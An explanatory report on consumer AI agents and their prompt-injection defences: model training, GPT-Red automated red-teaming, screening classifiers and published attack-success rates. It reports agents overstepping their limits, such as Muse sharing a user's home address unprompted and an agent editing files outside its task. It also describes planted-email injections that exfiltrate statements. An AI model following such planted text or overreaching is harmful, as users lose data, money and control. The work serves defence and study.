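# Consumer AI Agents and How Far Their Built-in Protections Can Be Relied On

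## What consumer AI agents do and how they can cause harm

A consumer AI agent is a product that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. It can read the person's email and files, browse the web, sign in to accounts, send messages and buy things. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all offered agents to the public, some of them free. An agent works with its user's own accounts and money, so the user bears the loss when it makes a mistake or a fraud against it succeeds. Vendors therefore add protections. They train the model to disregard instructions from strangers, screen the material it reads, check the actions it proposes, ask the user to approve some of them, and limit what it can reach. Google and OpenAI acknowledge that individual protections can fail.

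### The agent loop

TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* describes using Gemini Tasks, Google's AI agent, to return a sweater. Google's ordinary Gemini chatbot could have found the order in the reviewer's email and explained the shop's return policy. Gemini Tasks found the order, opened the retailer's website, worked out the policy, filled in the return form and then asked whether to submit it. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but if the agent had submitted the wrong form, the return would already have been under way.

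An agent is a model running in a loop. BGR's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Is An AI Model* describes the version that Google released to developers in October 2025. The model receives the user's request, a screenshot of the current web page and a history of recent actions, and chooses an action, such as clicking or typing. It then receives a new screenshot showing the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

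An agent's model proposes each action, and other software carries it out. menow.fr's *Google explique comment il donne un ordinateur isolé à chaque agent IA* describes this division in Google's system, where one component calls the model and organises the work while a separate virtual computer runs the browser, handles the files and keeps the results between steps. Google calls the model that decides the next step the "planner". This division is useful because a vendor can add a check between the planner's proposal and its execution.

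An example from Google's advertising shows how the loop works. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, a Google executive describes a surprise electricity bill of $389. Suppose a user in that position asks an agent to find out why the bill rose, using old statements in the user's email and the utility's website. The planner first proposes searching the inbox, and the email tool returns a batch of messages. After reading them, the planner proposes opening the utility's site, where the user signs in or approves the use of a saved password. The agent downloads the statements, compares hourly consumption with the tariff, reads the output and writes its answer. In the executive's case, the main cause was a heat pump that came on around 4 p.m., during peak pricing.

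At each step of this loop, the agent adds the result of its last action to the material the planner uses to choose the next one. The user wrote one sentence of that material, and companies, advertisers and strangers wrote nearly all the rest.

### The products in December 2026

Most of the newest agents work on their own computers in the vendor's data centre. OpenAI introduced agents called dots in September 2026. Each dot has a cloud computer, follows the email and calendar accounts that its user connects, and can start tasks before the user asks. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide and opened them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot can fill in a saved password with the user's approval. In the US, it can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves each purchase. More than 100 million people pay for some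 version of ChatGPT, which has over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

Google's equivalent, Gemini Tasks, was called Gemini Spark until 17 November 2026. That day, Google made it free in six countries, though phone calls and payments worked only in the US, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini Tasks ya hace diligencias por ti, pero Colombia quedó por fuera*. On 2 December, Google extended the free offer to 190 countries and territories. The exceptions are the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google* (2026). In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini app had one billion users, IT Masters Mag's *Google Cloud presenta el nuevo agente Gemini para empresas* (2026) reports.

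Both totals include the many people who only chat with the app. Meta's Muse is almost purely an agent, so its figures give a better idea of actual demand for agents. Muse launched in the US on 8 September 2026 and reached the UK in November. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of 10.9 million downloads in 40 days and 2.5 million daily users on 16 October. Muse connects to Gmail, calendars and other services, and draws on the user's Instagram and Facebook Marketplace content, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*.

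Other agents work on the user's own computer. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that the desktop version, available on every plan including the free one, can use local files, browse the web, and click and type in the user's other programs. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that works inside the user's browser. Batista's *Claude agora navega pela web de 2 jeitos* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had opened it to all paid plans. Anthropic's Cowork is a desktop agent that reads files on the local drive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, Cowork's browser is separate from the user's tabs and logins. Anthropic has begun merging Cowork with ordinary Claude chat on its Pro and Max plans. In October, Anthropic previewed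 Claude Duet, an always-on agent similar to dots, for US subscribers on a waiting list.

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent. Android Authority groups it with browsers that act on websites as well as display them. Microsoft offers similar functions in its Edge browser under the name Copilot.

OpenAI also used to have a browser of this kind, Atlas, which it launched in October 2025. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. Its functions moved into ChatGPT. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes two successors, a browser inside the desktop app and a cloud browser on OpenAI's servers. Much of what researchers and OpenAI published about agent security concerns Atlas, and those findings may not apply to the products that replaced it.

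Several of these agents no longer wait for a request. A dot looks for tasks, and ChatGPT Work can run a task on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email. A person who watches an agent shop for a charger may notice if it starts doing something else, but nobody is watching when an outside message starts a task overnight.

### Where the harm comes from

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, except that the target of the deception is the model rather than a person. In one of its examples, text planted in an apartment listing leads the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. In a more serious example, a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and an attacker's message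 leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It may make a mistake, such as misreading a document or booking the wrong day. It may also overreach by taking an action its user never authorised, often because the action would help finish the job. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that tries to modify files outside its task's folder after an earlier step fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) recounts an incident in which Muse gave someone on Facebook Marketplace a user's home address without permission and invited that person over. It also reports that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before it announced dots. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and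 that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Overreach is difficult to train away because persistence is most of what people want from an agent.

Users may also intend harm themselves, such as by asking an agent to send spam or buy up concert tickets in bulk. Vendors block such requests too, but those protections are meant to protect other people from the user. In both prompt injection and overreach, the agent acts against the user's interests, so the user needs to know whether the protections work.

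Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, also distinguishes accidental damage from planted instructions in his *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. In an entry of 8 August 2026, he says that injection worries him more. He has good reason, because an attacker can choose which mistake the agent makes and, having found one that works, send the same email to a million inboxes. An agent's own mistakes are more or less random, and many are harmless. However, OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant degree, whereas an agent can overreach without an attacker, as in the Marketplace incident, which happened to an ordinary user in an ordinary sale.

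The two also need partly different defences. A filter that scans emails for hostile text may stop an injection, but it can't stop an agent that oversteps on its own, because there is no hostile text to find.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and has some way of sending data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails because the agent has no private data to steal, does not read the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

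An agent can leak information without sending an email, because opening a web address can pass information to whoever runs the site. Willison therefore counts even the ordinary Claude chatbot as exposed, because it remembers past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic restricts which addresses Claude may open, but in July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a gap that Anthropic has since closed.

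The obvious remedy is to remove one of the three, which works well for some tasks. An agent that compares hotel prices, for example, does not need to be signed in to anything. But handling the electricity bill requires all three. The inbox that holds the private statements also holds messages from anyone who knows the address, so connecting it gives the agent both private data and untrusted content. An agent that can use the utility's website can also contact the outside world. Most of the errands in the vendors' advertisements, from chasing a refund to rearranging a meeting, have the same requirements. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, which will make it convenient to forward things to it but may also give strangers another way to send it messages.

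Passing Willison's trifecta test rules out data theft, which is a serious harm, but not other kinds of harm. The planted apartment listing harms the user without any private information leaving their account, and an agent with a payment card can lose its user money in the same way.

### The electricity bill with a planted email

In Google's security post, the agent doing the electricity-bill errand searches an inbox that contains a spoofed promotional email with hidden instructions. Suppose, in a slightly simpler version, that the email contains one instruction, to forward the billing statements to an outside address. The user never opens the email, but the agent does because it is searching for anything to do with electricity. If the instruction works, the planner adds a step to its plan, and the agent sends the statements and continues to the utility's website. The user then gets a correct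 and useful answer about a heat pump, which may give no sign that a stranger now has the household's name, address, account details and record of consumption.

The errand can still go wrong without the planted email. The user might ask only for an explanation, but the agent might notice that an off-peak tariff would be cheaper and switch the household to it. That would be overreach even if it saved money.

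An injected attack enters when the agent reads and does its damage when the agent acts. Vendors place protections at both points and in between, so that one may catch what another misses. This is known as defence in depth. Google says it builds each layer on the assumption that another could miss something. Product names differ between vendors, but the protections fall into five kinds.

| Protection | Point in the loop | Against the planted email | Against the unrequested tariff switch |
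|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | While the planner reads and chooses the next step | The planner treats the email as information and ignores its instruction | The planner keeps to the question the user asked |
| Content screening | After a tool returns content, before the planner reads it | A classifier, a model that sorts content into safe and suspicious, flags the email | No effect: there is no hostile text |
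| Action check | After the planner proposes an action, before software carries it out | A separate program or model blocks the forwarding | The same check blocks the switch |
| User approval | In a pause before certain actions | The user sees an unfamiliar recipient and refuses | The user sees a change of contract and refuses |
| Limits on access | Set before the task starts, enforced whenever the agent acts | The agent has no permission to send email | The agent can read the utility account but not change it |

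## Training models to ignore planted instructions

The planted email in the electricity-bill errand does no harm if the planner ignores its instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore train their models to treat web pages, emails and files as information rather than orders, and both publish scores for how well this works. The scores have improved sharply since late 2025, but they still vary widely with the kind of task and the number of tries the attacker gets.

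### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's training is based on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the text a model receives by its source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as system, developer, user and tool responses. The system and developer levels hold the rules set by OpenAI and by whoever built the product. The user's requests rank below those rules, and anything a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, ranks last. Each piece of text is labelled with its level, and the model learns to follow the higher level when two conflict. An order to forward the billing statements arrives at the lowest level and conflicts with the user's request, so the planner should keep looking for the cause of the bill.

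But the model learns to follow the labels through training, and nothing in how it is built prevents it from acting on low-ranking text. Banning this outright would stop agents from doing ordinary tasks. For example, someone who asks an agent to return a sweater wants it to follow the steps on the shop's returns page. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction on a page serves the user's task, and it can get this wrong.

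Developers teach this judgement through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In adversarial training, the developer plants hostile instructions in the practice tasks and rewards the model for resisting them. This requires many attacks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI explain that existing collections are too small, so a model can learn to resist the attacks in them while remaining vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on how the defence responds.

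### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's solution was to train another model to invent attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop that the company was running in December 2025 for Atlas, the browser it has since closed:

1. The attacker model drafts an injection meant to make the browser agent do something harmful, such as send an email or transfer money.
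2. It submits the draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent as though the agent had come across the injection during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the target's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft in light of that record and submits it again. After several rounds, it commits to a final version.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that succeed, which makes it better at finding the next ones.
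6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model against the best attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it has a record of the target's reasoning, which it does not show to the public. This record is also much more useful to the attacker model than a pass or fail result. Some of the harmful tasks took the agent tens or even hundreds of steps, and the result alone would not show where an attack failed.

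In OpenAI's published example, the attacker model plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI said its attacker model had also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming (authorized attacks by people looking for weaknesses) or in outside reports. After one such discovery, the company gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

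The December post is good evidence that the loop finds serious attacks. But OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so the post is weak evidence of how well the retrained agent resisted those attacks.

### GPT-Red

By July 2026, OpenAI had developed this approach into GPT-Red, an attacker model that it used in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

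The electricity-bill errand could serve as one round of this training. The training software would choose the errand, a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email, and a harmful goal, such as sending the statements to a stranger. GPT-Red would test drafts of its planted instructions on the defender, then submit a final version. The defender would resume the errand from the moment it opened the email. GPT-Red would earn a reward if the harm occurred, and the defender would earn one if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task. Without the requirement to finish, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to read email. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company also tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and found its normal abilities unaffected.

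GPT-Red works under a threat model that defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It may alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's instruction files. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. The rules make the attacks resemble what a stranger could do, although GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest request, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

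In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow range of successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, so that the attacker had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one experiment with nine models, an attack that worked on one model often failed on others. The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

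GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human competitors. GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

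### What GPT-5.6's scores measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, includes two tests that use known attacks. A score of 1 means that the model resisted all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 1.000 on connectors, which are links to services such as Gmail. It scored 0.910 on search and function calling, where the planted text arrives through web results or developer-supplied tools, so about one attack in eleven succeeded. The gap between the scores partly reflects the stronger attacks OpenAI used in the second test. GPT-5.1 scored far lower on both tests, with 0.649 on connectors and 0.423 on search and function calling.

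The perfect connector score offers limited reassurance, because GPT-5.5 also scored 1.000 on that test and GPT-Red still reliably broke that model. Testing with known attacks is useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, but developers have had time to train against those attacks or similar ones. An adaptive attacker can switch to a different attack when one fails.

Wallace and colleagues measured resistance to unfamiliar attacks more directly. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of its injection training, then tested it on those. GPT-5.6 had a perfect score on known attacks, but it resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. The researchers chose these attacks for their difficulty, and grading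 errors can prevent any model from reaching 100%, so an ordinary user would see far fewer failures.

Training helps greatly once an attack is known. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the time, even though OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy. GPT-5.6, trained with GPT-Red's help, resisted the same class 95.9% of the time.

OpenAI's July announcement highlighted a 0.05% failure rate for Sol against GPT-Red. That figure covers direct attacks, in which a chatbot's user tries to override higher-priority rules. A consumer whose agent reads email also faces indirect attacks, in which a third party plants the instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed in 3.77% of indirect attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models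 did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Wallace and colleagues ran their version of the indirect test without a product's surrounding safeguards, so it probably overstates how often an attack on a product would work.

Greater resistance to planted instructions did not make models more restrained in general. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. An agent could therefore become less likely to forward the billing statements on an attacker's instructions but more likely to switch the electricity tariff without being asked.

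### GPT-6 Astra and dots

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) dropped the connector test and the search and function-calling test because the company's newest models had nearly perfect scores on both. It reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

However, OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this test resembled the training. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, tested Astra with safeguards enabled on 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is smaller than in the earlier test, partly because the two tests used different measures, and a few persistent weak spots count for more when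 the attacker has 15 tries. But a smaller gain on outside attacks would also be expected if training helps most against the attacker used in training.

OpenAI ran further tests on dots, which it launched on GPT-6 Astra. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them written by GPT-Red. In another test, GPT-Red kept revising a single email in response to the dot's behaviour, making 2,638 attempts. OpenAI recorded no successes among these 19,238 attacks.

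The clean automated result is impressive, but human testers posing as coworkers, websites and other agents still found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI revised the instructions for when a dot should ask for approval, then retested some of the scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities unfixed because exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

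Later models do not always keep earlier gains. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it saw regressions in the new models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules. OpenAI adjusted the models in response. A jailbreak differs from an injection planted by a stranger, but both test a model's trained resistance, and Astra's September scores do not necessarily apply to its successor.

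### Anthropic's results

Anthropic publishes more detail about repeated attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, covers coding, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates programs through their graphical interface. For coding and computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan. It reported how often a single attempt succeeded and how many of the attacker's goals Shade achieved at least once in 200 attempts. For browsing, Anthropic's own adaptive attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. These are the attack success rates with safeguards switched on:

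| Setting | Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Single attempts | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | Goals reached within 200 attempts | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use | Single attempts | 25.2% | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Computer use | Goals reached within 200 attempts | 85.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Browser | All attempts | 0.46% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Browser | Scenarios with a success in ten attempts | 2.06% | 0.77% | 0.51% |

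The coding and computer-use figures are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The browser figures are for standard thinking with Anthropic's updated safeguards.

In computer use, a single attack on Sonnet 4.6 had an 8.0% chance of success, but an attacker given 200 attempts reached half of the goals. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always succeed, so Sonnet 4.6 must have resisted some goals much better than others. Anthropic probably tested only 14 goals, because all the 200-attempt figures for computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth. Shade reached slightly fewer goals, 42.9%, with the safeguards switched off, but that would be a difference of one goal in 14, which could easily be chance.

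Anthropic also ran the browser test without safeguards, which shows how well the model resists attacks by itself. With standard thinking, at least one attack succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's low score in the table therefore came almost entirely from protections outside the model, such as classifiers, which Sonnet 4.6 hardly needed in this test.

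Anthropic's later models did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports large gains in resisting injection in coding and computer use in its July 2026 Opus 5 card. Progress since 2025 has been rapid. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

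Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of a percent or two. The result is for Opus 5, and Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Willison (2026) discusses an email agent based on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He agrees that training has made such attacks much harder, but he would not rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. That limit is sensible, because even a very rare failure matters if it empties a bank account.

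### Why the setting matters

The fairest comparison in the Sonnet 4.6 card is between coding and computer use, because Anthropic tested both with the same attack tool, Shade, and allowed the same number of attempts. With extended thinking and safeguards on, Shade's attacks achieved none of their goals in coding and half of them in computer use. The browser figures don't show that browsing is safer than computer use, because Anthropic used a different attacker there and allowed it ten attempts instead of 200.

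One likely reason for the gap is that a screenshot mixes text from many sources. A connector returns an email as a separate item, which software can label as coming from outside. A screenshot can show the user's own document beside a stranger's comment, and the model has to infer who wrote each. Training has also covered some settings better than others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less practice with images and with attacks that unfold over several messages.

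The risk also depends on what actions an agent can take. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which are useful to an attacker who gains influence over it.

Trained behaviour may also fail to carry over from one setting to another. In small-scale tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 completed spreadsheet work for obviously criminal enterprises when it operated a graphical interface, although it refused such tasks in other settings. Those tests involved harmful requests from users rather than planted instructions, but they show why a score from coding or email tests is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it clicks through desktop programs, as ChatGPT Work can.

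### Why vendors' scores cannot be compared

OpenAI's 1.000 on connectors and Anthropic's 50.0% in computer use measure different things. OpenAI's score is the share of known attacks that its model resisted, whereas Anthropic's is the share of goals that an adaptive attacker reached within 200 attempts. A VentureBeat table comparing what companies had published by spring 2026 shows that their tests had little in common. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score, for connectors. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

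Even one company's figures can change between documents. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.9% of browser attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Sonnet 4.6 card gives 0.46% for the same model, but that test allowed the attacker ten attempts per environment instead of 100, and Anthropic had updated the safeguards since the first test. Anthropic and Gray Swan also corrected grading problems in one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, so its scores in the Sonnet 4.6 card may differ from those in earlier cards.

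The Gray Swan results for GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (2.0%) are both for 15 attempts, but they would support a ranking only if Gray Swan had also used the same attacks, grading, safeguards and reasoning settings for both. Even then, the ranking would apply only to the two models under test conditions, because the products built on them also differ in what they can access and when they ask for approval.

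## Screening web pages, emails and files before the agent reads them

Even a well-trained planner sometimes follows a planted instruction, so vendors also try to remove these instructions before the planner reads them. A classifier estimates whether each email, web page or file contains one. This works well against attacks that resemble known ones, but an attacker who can keep revising often gets past it. Screening also produces false alarms, and because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, these can far outnumber the real attacks it catches.

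### The spoofed email at Google's screening layer

Gemini uses what Google calls pre-planner safety classifiers to scan emails, files, web pages and search results before the planner receives them. If the agent's inbox search returns twelve monthly electricity statements and the spoofed promotional email, the classifiers examine all thirteen messages first.

This kind of classifier usually gives each item a score, which the product compares with a threshold. With scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.8, the statements might score below 0.1 and the spoofed email 0.95. The product can then pass an item to the planner unchanged, strip out the suspicious part, flag it with a warning, or block the whole request.

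Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini chooses between these options when it works with a user's emails and documents. Gemini answers normally if it finds no malicious instructions, leaves out the affected items if it finds some, and blocks the response if every item is suspicious. In the example, it would drop the spoofed email and work from the twelve statements. According to Google's guidance for administrators, the user would see the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". Google's description of the newer agent doesn't specify what happens after a classifier flags something, but dropping the email would work well here because the promotion isn't needed for the answer.

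If the classifier wrongly flagged last month's statement, the agent would lose the record it most needed and might fail at the errand. The notice would not tell the user which message was missing. If the classifier missed the spoofed email, the theft could still fail, because the planner might ignore the email's instruction and separate software rules restrict where the agent can send data.

Google built its classifiers using a catalogue of attacks it compiled with outside security researchers. Its posts don't give the classifiers' detection or false-alarm rates. The 2025 post's claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware refers to Gmail's ordinary mail defences, not its screening for injections.

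### What BrowseSafe++ found

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has published much more about detection. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported a 91% detection rate for BrowseSafe, the company's first detector. That figure appears to be an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If so, BrowseSafe may catch more or less than 91% of attacks.

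In October 2026, researchers at Perplexity and two universities released a larger test, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Most earlier tests used invented attacks, but 32,187 of these pairs contain injections from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy.

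Pairing each attacked page with a clean twin makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning irrelevant differences between pages. If all the attacked pages were forum posts and all the clean ones were news articles, a detector could appear accurate just by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to give the attacked page a higher score than its clean twin. BrowseSafe-Guard scores a page's text in short overlapping passages and uses the highest score for the whole page, so an attacker gains nothing by placing an injection near the end.

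Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with general-purpose models told to look for injections. These are some of the results on the remaining 9,175 pairs, with each page supplied as HTML, the code behind it. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy, F1 and false-alarm figures they report.

| Detector | Attacked pages detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% |
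| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.41% |

Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the best detectors on attacks, but only by also flagging two-thirds of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard did well on both measures. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general-purpose models, a difference that matters because a screening layer has to check everything the agent reads.

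However, BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on the same collection. The collection also leaves out some difficult attacks. A page from a real website was included only if the browser agent's existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases flagged it, and three leading models then confirmed the injection with at least four votes out of six. An injection that none of these methods could recognise would be missing, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be for all attacks on the web.

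### Page formats and languages

Different agents read web pages as HTML, Markdown (a simplified text version), the accessibility tree (a structured description that browsers also provide to screen readers), or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues checked that each injection appeared in all four formats, but BrowseSafe-Guard still performed differently on each. They also tested the text detector at a second threshold, chosen to reduce false alarms.

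| Page format | Detected at the main threshold | False alarms | Detected at the second threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 97% | 0.83% |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.40% | 84% | 0.88% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.77% | 83% | 1.24% |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.08% | Not reported | Not reported |

The format also affected which attacks a detector found. Detection in Markdown fell by only 4 points for injections that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for several subtler kinds. Screening a page in more than one format can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single text format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. But the detector would then also have three chances to flag a clean page by mistake.

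There is much less evidence on how detection varies by language. The collection covers dozens of languages, and in 24.4% of pairs the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues count the pages in each language but report detection results only for all languages combined. About nine in ten of the test injections are in English. Only 18 are in Korean, 17 in Japanese and four in Hindi, so readers can learn almost nothing from the overall scores about how well screening protects someone from an attack written in Hindi.

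A separate screening step can be useful even when the planner is a capable model, because a model can evidently follow an attack that it would recognise when screening. Fifteen models also carried out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when its only job was to look for attacks. The researchers counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that the injection requested, so many of these cases would have done little harm.

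### Attacks hidden in images

Because Chen and colleagues kept only injections that appeared in every format, their screenshot test leaves out attacks that exist only in an image. A seller could, for example, influence an agent by altering a product photo without adding any readable text to the page, and text screening would miss the change.

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks screenshots for attacks. It measures how much visual detail varies across the image, because they found that attacked images tended to be unusually smooth. It also extracts text from the original screenshot and from a copy with altered contrast, which can reveal writing too faint for a person to notice. It then searches that text for phrases that direct the agent to act, such as requests for a password.

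Across 2,185 malicious images covering eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard detected 66% on average. It wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images, and its F1 score was 0.75. Detection rates varied widely, from 82% for one group of attacks to 13% for another.

Du and colleagues also extracted the text from the same images and gave it to five text-based detectors. Four detected 0% to 7% of the attacks on average, and the fifth detected 29%. SnapGuard therefore detects far more of these attacks than text screening does, but it still misses a third of them. The missed attacks are a particular concern for agents that operate desktop programs, because these agents depend on screenshots.

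### Why false alarms lead to lenient thresholds

Real injections are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but they would make an excellent detector. Out of a million pages:

- 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99 and misses 1.
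- 999,900 are harmless. The detector flags 0.5% of them, or about 5,000.

Only about one flag in 51 is correct. If the product blocked every flagged page, it would interrupt users about 5,000 times to stop 99 attacks. A task that involved reading 50 harmless pages would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming each page had the same independent risk.

Searches for real injections have also turned up mostly false alarms. When Google looked for common injection phrases in an archive of billions of public web pages, most matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles that discussed prompt injection. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases, and they confirmed an injection in only 5.3% using their three models.

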